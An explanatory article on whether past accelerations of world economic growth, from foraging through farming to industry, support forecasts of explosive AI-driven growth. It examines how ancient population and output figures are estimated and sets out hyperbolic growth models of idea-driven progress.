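# Past Accelerations of Economic Growth as Evidence about AI Takeoff

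## Three eras of growth and the argument from them to AI

Economic growth is the increase over time in how much people produce. For most of human history it was too slow for anyone to notice within a lifetime. It sped up after people took up farming, and sped up much more with industry. Since the late 1990s, a few economists and AI researchers have treated this history as evidence about artificial intelligence (AI). They reason that because growth has sped up before, AI that could do most human work might speed it up again, perhaps within a few years. Other economists think the history is much weaker evidence. The two sides disagree about how good the historical record is, what caused the earlier accelerations, and whether the same causes apply to AI.

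### Measuring growth over very long periods

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity increases in a year. Tiny rates are easier to think about as doubling times, the number of years a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. For slow growth, the doubling time is roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate, so an economy growing at 1% a year doubles in about 70 years. ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026. At that rate, it would double in about 23 years.

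The usual measure is gross world product (GWP), the total value of goods and services produced in the world in a year, adjusted for prices. Nobody measured GWP in antiquity, but researchers can estimate it roughly from population because most economies before about 1800 were Malthusian, meaning that extra output led to more people rather than to lastingly higher income per person. A better plough, for example, raised the harvest and let more children survive, and after some generations a larger population lived at about the old standard of living.

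*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), an essay for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, begins its GWP series in this way. About 4 million people lived in 10,000 BCE, and at a subsistence income of $400 each they produced $1.6 billion a year in 1990 dollars. The series reaches about $74 trillion in 2019, a 46,000-fold increase, or between fifteen and sixteen doublings. At an even pace each doubling would have taken nearly 800 years, but the latest took nineteen.

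### Foraging, farming and industry

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, described the three eras in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum. The doubling times and speed-ups below are Hanson's, and the annual rates are calculated from them.

| Era | Rough start | Doubling time | Growth per year | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 2 million years ago | about 250,000 years | 0.0003% | – |
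| Farming | 10,000 years ago | about 900 years | 0.08% | about 250 times |
| Industry | the past few centuries | about 15 years | 4.7% | about 60 times |

These numbers vary widely in quality. The foraging figure comes from two population estimates, about 10,000 early humans at the start and 4 million at the end, and assumes fairly steady growth between them. The industrial figure describes the fast decades after 1950. Using the 2026 doubling time of 23 years instead makes growth in the industrial era about 40 times as fast as in the farming era, rather than 60 times.

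The size of an acceleration also depends on what one measures. In *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, Clancy (2026), who thinks the precedent is overstated, used UK output per person, which excludes population growth. Its growth rate rose roughly 15-fold, from about 0.07% a year between 1252 and 1652 to about 1.02% a year between 1850 and 1913. That is a quarter of Hanson's factor for the same event.

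In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) describes the acceleration without dividing history into eras. Using Roodman's series, he finds that GWP growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise thus took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. Another tenfold rise would bring growth to 30% a year, Davidson's threshold for "explosive growth". At that rate, the world economy would double in under three years.

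### The steps of the argument

Writers on the subject put the argument in different ways, but most versions share four steps:

1. The growth rate of the world economy has risen sharply at least twice, with farming and with industry.
2. Those accelerations had features in common.
3. AI able to do most human work could be another case of the same kind.
4. Growth might therefore speed up again by a large factor, and might do so quickly.

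On the second step, Hanson's main observation is that each transition took less time than the economy had previously needed to double. The transition to farming took a few millennia, compared with a foraging doubling time of a quarter of a million years, and the transition to industry took a few centuries, compared with a farming doubling time of 900 years. In a later post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson adds that roughly similar numbers of people have lived in each era. Few people, if any, foresaw either transition.

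The third step needs a reason to single out AI from the many inventions that left growth about where it was. IEEE Spectrum gives one reason: most inventions improve one part of the economy and have diminishing returns because the other parts stay the same, whereas human labour is used in every part. Wages alone make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, and factories can make machines much faster than parents and schools can raise and train workers. Davidson's reason is a feedback loop. For most of history, more ideas led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when families in the richest countries began having fewer children as they grew richer. AI systems that could replace workers and researchers might restore it, since a richer economy can build more of them. Both accounts assume that AI can do nearly all the tasks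 people do, and Davidson counts the limits of automation among the main objections.

The fourth step is a forecast from a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to a new case to base a forecast on. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this taking an "outside view". An inside view works from the particulars of the case, and here it points to slow growth. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) gives three reasons: population growth is on course to fall, output per person in the United States has risen by a steady 1.7% a year since 1820, and poorer countries will have less catching up to do as they get richer. Together these suggest that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. The outside view sets such particulars aside and forecasts from how often, and by how much, growth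 has changed before.

The reference class is small, which weakens the argument. In a 2008 passage reproduced in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Hanson counted perhaps four members: the appearance of animal brains, of humans, of farming and of industry. The first two are not economic events in the ordinary sense. Hanson also predicted that people would claim the next case was special. With so few precedents, it is hard to show that such a claim is wrong.

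How well the argument works depends on how strong a conclusion one draws from it. Davidson draws a modest one from the historical record alone: growth has risen a lot in the past, nobody fully understands why, and 120 years of steady growth is too little to rule out another rise. Hanson goes further and extrapolates from the size of past accelerations, which would cut the doubling time of the world economy from years to weeks or months. Forecasts from inside the AI industry mostly fall between these two positions. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, quote predictions ranging from 10–15% a year to a doubling every year. Moll and Imas themselves consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline for the next ten to fifteen years, even though they expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively.

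That combination is coherent because AI progress and economic growth are different things. AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to transforming the economy or far surpassing people. During a takeoff, AI could improve quickly while measured economic output responds slowly. Growth can also speed up without rapid AI progress. Hanson's forecast requires only machines that do most mental work about as well as people do, however slowly they improve after that.

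### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Much of the dispute concerns the shape of the growth curve, and two shapes matter most.

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes the same time. Suppose an economy of size 1 doubles every 100 years. Its size is 2 after 100 years, 4 after 200 years, and 1,024 after 1,000 years. It eventually gets very large, but it is finite at every date.

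Now suppose the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the second 500, the third 250, and so on, each taking half as long as the one before. The economy reaches size 2 in year 1,000, size 4 in year 1,500 and size 8 in year 1,750. The doublings never stop, yet the time they need adds up to a finite sum:

1,000 + 500 + 250 + 125 + … = 2,000 years.

After ten doublings the economy is at size 1,024 and about two years remain. After twenty it has passed a million, with less than seventeen hours to go. In year 2,000 the curve goes to infinity. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage rate rises as a power of the level, and the date at which the curve blows up is a finite-time singularity. (Hanson uses "singularity" more loosely, for any abrupt jump in growth, with no infinity implied.)

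One equation covers both shapes:

growth rate = s × level^B

The level is population or GWP, and s is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent B, the scale effect, determines how strongly growth responds to the level.

- With B = 0 the level drops out, since any number to the power 0 is 1. The growth rate is always s, and growth is exponential.
- With B between 0 and 1 the growth rate rises with the level, but less than in proportion. If B is 0.5, the economy has to quadruple before its growth rate doubles. Each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, so a first doubling of 1,000 years leads to infinity after about 3,400.
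- With B = 1 the growth rate is proportional to the level. Twice the economy grows at twice the rate, and doubling times halve, as in the 2,000-year example.

Any B above 0 gives a singularity, and the number of years until it arrives is 1 divided by the product of B and the current annual growth rate. An economy growing at 1% a year with B = 0.5 would reach it in 1 / (0.5 × 0.01) = 200 years. *Historical economic growth trends*, a page by the AI research project AI Impacts, also gives about 200 years, based on its own reading of the GWP record.

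No real economy becomes infinite, so a model whose fitted curve has a singularity must fail before that date. The best-known example is from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to two thousand years of population figures and announced, apparently as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked in 1968 and had halved by 2020, and nothing unusual happened on the predicted date. Open Philanthropy's essay gives one reason why infinities cannot happen, which is that real innovations take time to adopt, whereas the equation treats them as spreading instantly. Output could still become enormous before such delays slowed growth, so the model's failure at infinity does not show how far growth might go first.

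Usage of these terms varies. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, mostly reserves "hyperbolic" for the case where the growth rate is proportional to the level (B = 1). Roodman objected in a comment on Garfinkel's post that what matters is whether B is above 0, because a positive B below 1 still leads to a singularity, only later. The wider term "superexponential" covers any growth whose percentage rate keeps rising, including some curves that steepen forever without reaching infinity at any finite date.

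### Separate modes or one accelerating curve

Researchers have read the long record in two ways. On one reading, history consists of a few separate growth modes, which are periods when the world economy grows at a roughly constant rate set by one dominant way of producing. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) presented the first formal model of this kind. In the equation, B is 0 within each mode, and s jumps when a new mode takes over. The new mode starts as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy, and world growth speeds up only once that part has become large. On this reading, a forecaster has to judge whether another mode will come.

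The other reading is that growth has followed one curve. The constant s stays the same throughout, B is above 0, and the growth rate has risen with the size of the economy, subject to random shocks. The economist Michael Kremer fitted such an equation to population in 1993, and Roodman fitted one to GWP. On this reading, farming and industry were small deviations from a longer acceleration. The question for a forecaster is whether that acceleration is continuing, given that growth in recent decades has been slower than the curve implies.

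Several kinds of evidence can help in choosing between these readings and in judging what either implies about AI. Only reconstructed figures for population and output span all three eras, and they give the rough size of the accelerations. Growth theory can explain why a bigger economy might grow faster, and under what conditions that would stop. Fitting curves to the record gives specific values of B or of doubling times, which can be tested against later data. Archaeology provides a check on early population growth that does not depend on historians' guesses at world totals. Economic historians can date the industrial acceleration and study its causes in the few countries where it began. Comparing regions helps to establish how many times an acceleration started independently, and so how many cases the reference class has. Modern national accounts are the most reliable figures, and they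 record well over a century of nearly steady growth in the richest economies. Energy use and other physical or social measures can show whether the pattern depends on putting a money value on the distant past. Past output data cannot establish whether AI would do for growth what farming and industry did, so that question requires evidence about AI itself.

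## How past world population and output are estimated

Every figure for GWP before the nineteenth century is an estimate of population multiplied by an estimate of average income. Population accounts for nearly all the early growth. In Roodman's series, it rises 42-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, while income per person rises by 17%. The reliability of the long record therefore depends mostly on how well researchers can estimate populations that nobody counted.

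### From household rolls to assumed densities

*How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (Newberry, 2023) describes three ways to estimate a past population: from mutations in the genes of living people, from the density of archaeological remains, and by educated guesswork. Newberry finds the first two too unreliable or too patchy for world totals over many millennia. All six main series that the survey compares use guesswork, and the guesses are based on less evidence the further back they go.

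A few countries have good evidence of their population in 1500. Where a reliable later census exists, along with records of births and deaths, demographers can work backwards from the census total by subtracting births and adding back deaths and emigrants. They have used this method to estimate England's population as far back as 1541. Tax and household rolls also help, though converting households to people requires assuming a household size. Most of the world has neither kind of record for 1500, and for those places McEvedy and Jones (1978), in *Atlas of World Population History*, often based their estimates on better-documented neighbours. They took the doubling of population in most European countries between 1000 and 1300 as strong evidence that it doubled in the others too. They also estimated Afghanistan's population as half of Iran's at every date before 1900.

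By 1 CE, most of the written evidence comes from the Roman and Chinese empires. Elsewhere, McEvedy and Jones tended to estimate population from the type of farming or herding people practised and how many people per square kilometre it could support. These estimates partly depend on assumptions about the economy, so using them to measure the economy is partly circular.

For 10,000 BCE there are no written records at all, and the method is simply density times area. McEvedy and Jones start from apes:

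1. Gorillas live at about one per square kilometre.
2. Early humans ate meat as well as plants. Each step up the food chain wastes most of the energy in the food, so the same land supports fewer meat-eaters. McEvedy and Jones cut the density to one person per ten square kilometres, and note that Aboriginal Australians lived at similar densities.
3. *Homo erectus*, an early human species, ranged over about 68 million square kilometres. If a quarter of that was habitable, there were about 1.7 million people.
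4. Later humans roughly doubled their territory by spreading into the far north, Australia and the Americas, and the climate improved. That makes about 4 million people in 10,000 BCE.

The figure of 4 million people at the start of most long-run growth charts comes from this calculation, and it may not be far off. *Reconstructing the biogeography of a hunter-gatherer planet using machine-learning* uses a model trained on ethnographic and environmental data to estimate that the whole planet would hold 6.1 million foragers, give or take 2 million. This method also multiplies density by area, but it does not use gorilla data.

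### The first two million years

Estimates for earlier dates are weaker still. The ecologist Edward Deevey published the most widely used ones in a 1960 article in *Scientific American*. For 300,000 BCE, he multiplied 0.012 people per square kilometre by 85 million square kilometres and got 1 million people. He put the population at 125,000 in 1 million BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE.

Hanson dismissed Deevey's estimates as forty-year-old speculations and substituted two newer figures, about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million between 1 million and 500,000 BCE. Roodman checked both and went back to Deevey's estimates. The 10,000 figure comes from genetic evidence of a population bottleneck and refers to the breeding population, the people from whom everyone alive today descends. The total population would also include children, people who left no descendants, and groups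 that died out, so it could be many times larger.

The half million comes from a 1984 paper by the anthropologist Kenneth Weiss, who also multiplied a population density by an area. The paper gives 0.28 people per square kilometre and 34.5 million square kilometres, which multiply to 9.65 million people. That is about nineteen times the total Weiss printed and more than twice the usual figure for 10,000 BCE. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed that the paper contained an error.

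The choice makes little difference to the long-run average growth rate. Growth from Hanson's 10,000 people to 4 million takes 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years, while Deevey's figures imply one every 200,000 years. *Human Population Size at onset of Neolithic 10000 years before present*, an entry in the BioNumbers database of biological quantities, quotes the geneticists' description of their own growth curve, an exponential from 10,000 people at the beginning to 6 million at the end. None of these calculations can show whether growth was steady, because they use only the starting and ending populations, and Newberry thinks that forager populations almost certainly rose and fell.

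### Why the series agree

Roodman notes that published estimates of world population for the same date rarely differ by more than 30%. This agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, because the researchers mostly copied one another. For his 1993 curve fit, Kremer used McEvedy and Jones back to 10,000 BCE and Deevey before that. De Long (1998) used Kremer's figures in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, and remarked that another choice would hardly have mattered because the series were so close together.

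Newberry traced several more of these links. The economic historian Angus Maddison used McEvedy and Jones's estimates to fill gaps and relied heavily on them for the period before 1500. McEvedy and Jones relied on work from decades earlier, especially a 1948 study by Josiah Russell. The French demographer Jean-Noël Biraben, who produced the main rival series, wrote that he had neither the means nor the time to look for new data. He collected the published figures for each country, then "drew a curve through these figures and extended it into the past".

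Researchers in the Netherlands built HYDE, the History Database of the Global Environment, to map population and land use for climate models. It is newer than McEvedy and Jones, but Newberry found its version 3.2 essentially identical to their figures, apart from United Nations data for recent decades and some local estimates whose origin Newberry could not establish. Many readers now see these numbers in Our World in Data's *Population* (2024), which takes its continental totals before 1800 directly from HYDE. Roodman excludes HYDE's population figures because the database fills in values at regular intervals, and anyone who fits a curve to them would be treating interpolated values as evidence.

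HYDE has had several newer releases, including version 3.5, published in June 2025 (Klein Goldewijk 2025, *HYDE data for the Global Carbon Budget (2025)*). The version history kept by the Dutch Colonial Environmental History Network lists radiocarbon dates for the onset of farming in Eurasia among the additions. These dates help show where and when farmers lived, but they are not counts of people. Caldwell and Schindlmayr (2002), in *Historical Population Estimates*, doubted that better research would ever produce reliable totals for dates before the eighteenth century. They traced the consensus on growth after 1650 to a few authors from the early and mid-twentieth century, and found that it rested on "surprisingly insecure data".

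A comparison table from the U.S. Census Bureau shows the limits of agreement about early world population. For the five dates it lists between 4000 and 500 BCE, it has only McEvedy and Jones's series. For 1 CE it has seven series, which range from 170 million to 400 million, with McEvedy and Jones's the lowest.

McEvedy and Jones chose such a low figure for 1 CE, about 100 million below their figure for 1000, partly because they thought this gap fitted better on "the sort of exponentially rising curve" that everyone agreed described human population. Population grows by 56% over those thousand years in their series, whereas Biraben's shows no net growth, with 255 million people in 1 CE and 254 million in 1000. Economists who fit growth curves to McEvedy and Jones's data are therefore partly recovering a shape that the compilers put there.

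### Adding income

Maddison produced the standard estimates of past income. His world totals, in 1990 dollars, cover only 1 CE, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700, 1820, 1870, 1913 and more recent years. The Maddison Project at the University of Groningen continues his work but revises only country and regional figures, so Roodman kept Maddison's 2010 world figures and adjusted them for new work on Western Europe. The long-run GDP series at Our World in Data (2026), which starts at 1 CE and was updated in July 2026, still combines Maddison's 2010 database with the Maddison Project's 2023 release.

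Writers disagree about how much the early figures mean. The magazine Asterisk compares the figure for Roman Italy with modern incomes and finds that an average Roman was a little better off than an average Malawian in 2022 and a little worse off than an average Madagascan. *Economists vs Historians on Economic History*, a post on the history blog Book and Sword, rejects such estimates, arguing that the data needed to calculate ancient world income do not exist and that totals for dates so far apart hide the famines, wars and good years that people lived through.

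De Long used one of two methods for extending income estimates back before Maddison's first date, inferring income from population growth. The method assumes a Malthusian economy, in which population grows faster when people are better off. Between 1820 and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with $1,165 more income per person. By this relation, an earlier population growing at 0.1% a year would have had about $117 more income per person than one that was not growing.

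Roodman objects that the relation comes from the decades when the world was escaping its Malthusian limits, so it may not describe the millennia before. It also gives strange results. Because world population stalled around 1300, De Long's formula puts income then at $331, slightly below its figure for foragers a million years earlier. Roodman's own series puts it at $551.

Roodman's method is simpler. He assumed a subsistence income of $400 for 10,000 BCE and earlier, took $467 from Maddison for 1 CE, and assumed that income rose in step with population between them. In 1000 BCE there were 50 million people. On a logarithmic scale, that is 68% of the way from 4 million to 168 million, which puts income 68% of the way from $400 to $467, at $444.

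With this rule, GWP between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE always grows about 4% faster than population. If population grows at 0.050% a year, GWP grows at 0.052%. Because the GWP series for those ten thousand years is derived from the population series, fitting a curve to both is only one test of the curve. The rule can also get the direction of income changes wrong. Historians think that incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death killed much of the workforce, but in Roodman's series world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400 because population fell. Roodman points out this discrepancy.

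### How much the income assumption matters

The table multiplies one set of world population estimates (168 million people in 1 CE, 265 million in 1000 and 438 million in 1500) by four different sets of figures for income per person.

| Income assumption | Income per person in 1, 1000 and 1500 | GWP growth per year, 1–1000 | GWP growth per year, 1000–1500 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change in income | any constant | 0.046% | 0.101% | 2.2 times |
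| Inferred from population growth (De Long) | $404, $494, $512 | 0.066% | 0.108% | 1.6 times |
| Maddison's 2010 figures | $467, $453, $566 | 0.043% | 0.145% | 3.4 times |
| Maddison's figures as revised by Roodman | $467, $453, $625 | 0.043% | 0.165% | 3.9 times |

The four versions give fairly similar average growth over the full 1,500 years, between 0.064% and 0.083% a year, so the economy doubles every 830 to 1,080 years. Their estimates of the acceleration vary more, from 1.6 to 3.9 times, because they combine the same population figures with different guesses about income. The largest speed-up comes from revising one region's income at one date.

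De Long's treatment of new goods has a similar effect on the industrial era. Standard measures value past output at recent prices, which doesn't account for most modern goods being unavailable in 1800 at any price. De Long estimated that about three quarters of world spending now goes on kinds of goods that did not exist then. In some growth models, real output is proportional to purchasing power times the number of goods available. On that basis, he "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied growth in income per person since 1800 by four.

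With this adjustment, world output grows 234-fold between 1800 and 2000 instead of 59-fold, or 2.8% a year instead of 2.1%. The adjustment doesn't change growth before 1800, so it makes the industrial era look faster relative to the farming era. Roodman left it out because goods also improved and multiplied between 800 and 1800, and nobody knows by how much.

AI Impacts used De Long's series without the adjustment, while Hanson used the adjusted version. From 1950 to 2000, the adjusted series doubles every 15 years, which is the doubling time Hanson gives for industry. The unadjusted series doubles every 18 years. When Equitable Growth reprinted De Long's paper in 2014, he added that it was time to update it.

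### What survives the errors

HYDE lists the uncertainty in its population figures as ±1% for 2000, ±5% for 1900, ±25% for 1700, ±75% for 1 CE and ±100% for 10,000 BCE. Roodman uses these margins to give ancient data less weight in his curve fits, but notes that they have no stated confidence level. They are best read as a rough ranking of reliability, since a margin of ±100% includes a population of zero.

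The spread of published estimates provides a more usable test. The next table combines the lowest and highest totals that the U.S. Census Bureau lists for each date to show the slowest and fastest population growth those totals allow.

| Period | Slowest growth per year | Fastest growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 0.028% | 0.060% |
| 1 to 1500 CE | 0.004% | 0.077% |
| 1500 to 1900 | 0.26% | 0.36% |
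| 1900 to 1950 | 0.62% | 1.0% |

The industrial-era acceleration is robust to errors in the historical estimates. Even the slowest growth rate after 1500 is more than three times the fastest rate before 1500, and growth speeds up again after 1900, when censuses cover much of the world.

The acceleration with farming is also well supported, at least as a difference between averages. Two million years is so long that no plausible starting population would change this. If a single couple had grown to 10 million people by 10,000 BCE, the average rate would still be only 0.0008% a year, less than a thirtieth of the slowest rate in the table for 10,000 BCE to 1 CE. But any species that lasts two million years and ends up with a few million members has grown very slowly on average, even if it often grew quickly for a few centuries and then crashed. So the slow average gives little reason to think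 that forager populations grew at a steady rate.

These estimates are too uncertain to establish whether growth accelerated during the farming era. The ranges for the first two periods overlap almost completely, so growth after 1 CE could have been faster than before, slower, or close to zero. Better estimates would help distinguish a single accelerating curve, which predicts that growth sped up in those millennia, from a sequence of separate modes, which predicts that it mostly did not.

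Precise dates for changes in growth are just as fragile, including Davidson's dates for passing 0.03% a year (around 5000 BCE) and 0.3% (around 1400). The first date depends on McEvedy and Jones's estimates that population rose from 5 million in 5000 BCE to 7 million a thousand years later. Other estimates for 5000 BCE go as high as 20 million, which would mean that growth passed 0.03% about five thousand years earlier and that population then fell. For the second date, GWP in Roodman's table grows by 0.37% a year between 1400 and 1500, but population growth accounts for only 0.22 percentage points of that. The rest comes from a rise in income per person from $541 to $625, and the $541 is an interpolation.

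The size of population declines is also hard to estimate. Biraben estimates that world population fell by a fifth between 200 and 400 CE, while McEvedy and Jones estimate that it stayed flat at 190 million. Both estimate a decline between 1300 and 1400, of 13% in Biraben's series and 3% in McEvedy and Jones's.

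## The theory that more people produce faster technical progress

Population estimates suggest that growth sped up with farming and again with industry. One possible explanation is the feedback loop that Davidson describes, in which more people produce more ideas, and those ideas make it possible to support a larger population.

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, illustrates the theory in *Growth and Ideas* (2004). Suppose a small early population takes 1,000 years to discover a useful idea. The idea raises income, and the population grows until income falls back to subsistence. The larger population might then find the next idea in 800 years, and the wait gets shorter each time the cycle repeats.

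### Where the theory came from

The loop works because ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at the same time. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) compares computers with a spreadsheet program. A million workers need a million computers, but someone only has to write the program once, however many people use it.

Paul Romer built this point into growth theory in 1990 and later won a Nobel Prize for it. A factory's owner can double output by building a second factory with the same machines, land and number of workers, because nobody has to invent the design again. Doubling these physical inputs while also improving the design therefore more than doubles output, which economists call increasing returns.

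Kuznets (1960), in *Population Change and Aggregate Output*, argued that a larger population contains more potential inventors, and that each would be more productive because people in large populations can specialise and exchange ideas more easily. Boserup (1965) proposed instead that people adopt new techniques when the old ones can no longer feed them all. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, found Boserup's theory hard to reconcile with history. If need drives invention, people should invent less as they get richer, but income and the pace of invention rose together.

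In 1988, Ronald Lee combined Boserup's idea with a Malthusian economy. In his model, the growth rate of technology depends on the logarithm of population, so going from 1 million people to 10 million speeds up progress by as much as going from 10 million to 100 million. Growth accelerates forever in this model but has no singularity, because a logarithm rises too slowly to produce one, as Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

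### Kremer's derivation

Kremer's version does lead to a singularity, and it takes only four steps.

1. **Output.** Output is A × P^α, where A is the level of technology, P is population and α is between 0 and 1. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Income per person is A / P^(1−α).
2. **Subsistence.** Population adjusts at once to keep income per person at a fixed level. This means that A must stay proportional to P^(1−α), so the growth rate of P equals the growth rate of A divided by (1−α).
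3. **Ideas.** Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are, and each invention improves technology by the same percentage. The growth rate of A is therefore g × P, where g is research productivity per person.
4. **Result.** Combining steps 2 and 3 gives:

growth rate of P = [g / (1−α)] × P

This is the equation growth rate = s × level^B with B = 1.

The quantity 1−α is the share of output that goes to land. Kremer thought one third was a generous estimate, because sharecropping landlords usually took less than half the crop and even very poor economies had some work outside farming. With a land share of one third, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

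This model uses the same equation and parameters throughout history, with no change in 10,000 BCE or in 1800, and it produces a very long period of slow growth followed by a short period of fast growth. In this model, growth can therefore accelerate without a special cause, such as a change in culture or a uniquely important invention.

### What the assumptions do

The model's least realistic assumption is that population adjusts instantly to keep income at subsistence. This holds income constant, so all technical progress turns into population growth. In reality, people can have children only so fast, while technical progress in the model keeps getting faster.

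Kremer also analysed a version in which population takes time to respond. Population has to grow faster to keep pace with faster progress, and that requires higher income per person. Income therefore rises slowly at first. Eventually population can't keep up at any income, and income starts to rise quickly. If richer families also have fewer children, population growth then falls. So the simple model is a reasonable approximation while progress is slow, but it fails for the last two centuries. If population growth has a maximum rate, the singularity also disappears, because population and the growth rate of technology stay finite at every date.

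The third step treats everyone as part of one pool of inventors. This requires ideas to spread, though they can spread very slowly. The step doesn't imply that countries with more people should be richer. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but could use technology from at least as many inventors.

The third step also assumes that income doesn't affect inventiveness. Kremer doubted this because research productivity was low in poor, populous countries such as China and India. If poverty makes people less inventive, adding people could reduce total inventions by making everyone poorer. With a land share of one third, this would happen only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income. The problem also matters less over millennia, because average income in a Malthusian economy stays about the same.

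### When ideas get harder to find

The assumption that each invention improves technology by the same percentage conflicts with modern data. This assumption implies that the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers. According to *Growth and Ideas*, the number of scientists and engineers in research in five large rich countries rose more than eightfold between 1950 and 1993. Growth in the United States stayed roughly the same.

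Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed a modified model to fit this evidence. Its idea equation can be written as:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^β

R is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The other two parameters describe the obstacles to faster progress:

- **Duplication (λ).** Researchers working at the same time sometimes make the same discovery. If λ is 1, doubling their number doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.75, doubling their number raises it by only 68%.
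- **Difficulty (β, which is different from the scale effect B).** As technology advances, further percentage improvements may get harder. If β is 0, they don't, as in Kremer's simple model. If β is 1, each idea adds a fixed amount to technology, which is a shrinking percentage of the total.

The same equation appears in recent models of AI progress, with AI systems as the researchers.

Estimates of β vary widely. Jones (2022) reports a value of about 0.2 for computer chips, where doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as much research effort by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. The estimates are around 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans, and about 3 for the whole US economy if there is no duplication of research.

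What the equation implies for growth depends on what determines population. Suppose first that population grows at a constant rate n for reasons outside the model, and that a fixed share of people do research. Growth is then steady when the number of researchers rises just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty:

growth rate of A = λ × n / β

With λ = 1, β = 0.5 and population growth of 1% a year, technology improves by 2% a year. If it improves faster than that, new ideas become harder to find faster than the number of researchers grows, and growth slows back to 2%. If population stops growing, technology keeps improving, but its growth rate falls towards zero.

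Now suppose instead that population responds to output, as in Kremer's second step. Since A is proportional to P^(1−α), substituting it into the idea equation gives:

growth rate of P = constant × P^(λ − β × (1−α))

The scale effect B is therefore λ minus β times the land share. Growth is hyperbolic if B is positive, exponential if it is zero, and slowing if it is negative. For example, with a land share of one third, doubling the population requires 26% better technology. Twice as many people are then looking for ideas, but ideas are harder to find, so growth accelerates only if the effect of having more people is larger than the effect of the added difficulty.

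| Case | λ | β | Land share | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer's simple model | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Each idea adds a fixed amount | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| Kremer's values matching both early and modern growth | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Difficulty as in the US economy | 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| The same, with a smaller land share | 1 | 3 | 1/10 | 0.7 |

The fourth case is exactly on the boundary. The feedback loop still operates, but it produces exponential growth, as within one of Hanson's growth modes. The last case uses the land share that Kremer tried when he added capital, such as tools and buildings, to the model. Growth accelerates in this case, even though ideas are just as hard to find. The theory can therefore produce either pattern, depending on numbers that are poorly known for the distant past. The US estimate comes from data since 1930, and the difficulty of improving modern technology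 is a poor guide to how hard it was to improve Bronze Age farming.

Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, derives the same condition and shows that if it fails, technology and population still grow forever, but income per person stops rising and an industrial revolution never happens. Nonrivalry alone is not enough to prevent this outcome, because the increasing returns from ideas must also outweigh the diminishing returns from fixed land.

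### Why steady growth is hard to explain

Roodman's growth model has four inputs: technology, capital, population and skills. Society reinvests part of its output in each, but each also shrinks over time as machines break, people die and knowledge is lost. When all four inputs depend on output, growth in the model typically either explodes or gives way to decline.

A version with one input shows why:

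growth rate = s × level^B − d

Here d is the rate at which the input wears away. Suppose that B is 1, d is 1% a year, and reinvestment exactly offsets the losses when the economy's level is 100. An economy at 101 grows by 0.01% a year at first and then faster as its level rises, while an economy at 99 shrinks by 0.01% a year at first and then faster as its level falls.

Roodman ran two simulations of the full model that differed only in their starting conditions. Population started at 1 in both, while the other three inputs started at 0.03117 in the first and at 0.03107, about 0.3% lower, in the second. The first economy barely changed for a long time and then exploded around 1800, because Roodman had chosen the starting value to produce that date. The second declined into a poverty trap.

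Economists avoid this instability in textbook models by assuming that at least one input, usually technology, grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. The models produce steady growth because of this assumption. Roodman concludes that economists can explain accelerating growth more easily than the steady growth of the last two centuries. In his example, the instability could disappear only if β reached about 9, but he estimates from US data that it is about 3.

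Jones accepts that every model of sustained exponential growth needs an assumption of this kind. He thinks population is the most natural place for it, because people, like cells, reproduce in proportion to their numbers. But Roodman points out that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about the same rate. In later work, Jones attributes only about a fifth of US growth since 1950 to population growth. He attributes most of the rest to more education, a larger share of people doing research, and better use of talent, none of which can increase forever. If this is right, recent steady growth is partly the result of temporary changes that happened to offset one another.

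But Roodman's result is about a family of equations that include no physical limits on output. A real economy with the same feedback loops could reach such limits long before growth became explosive.

### Objections to the theory

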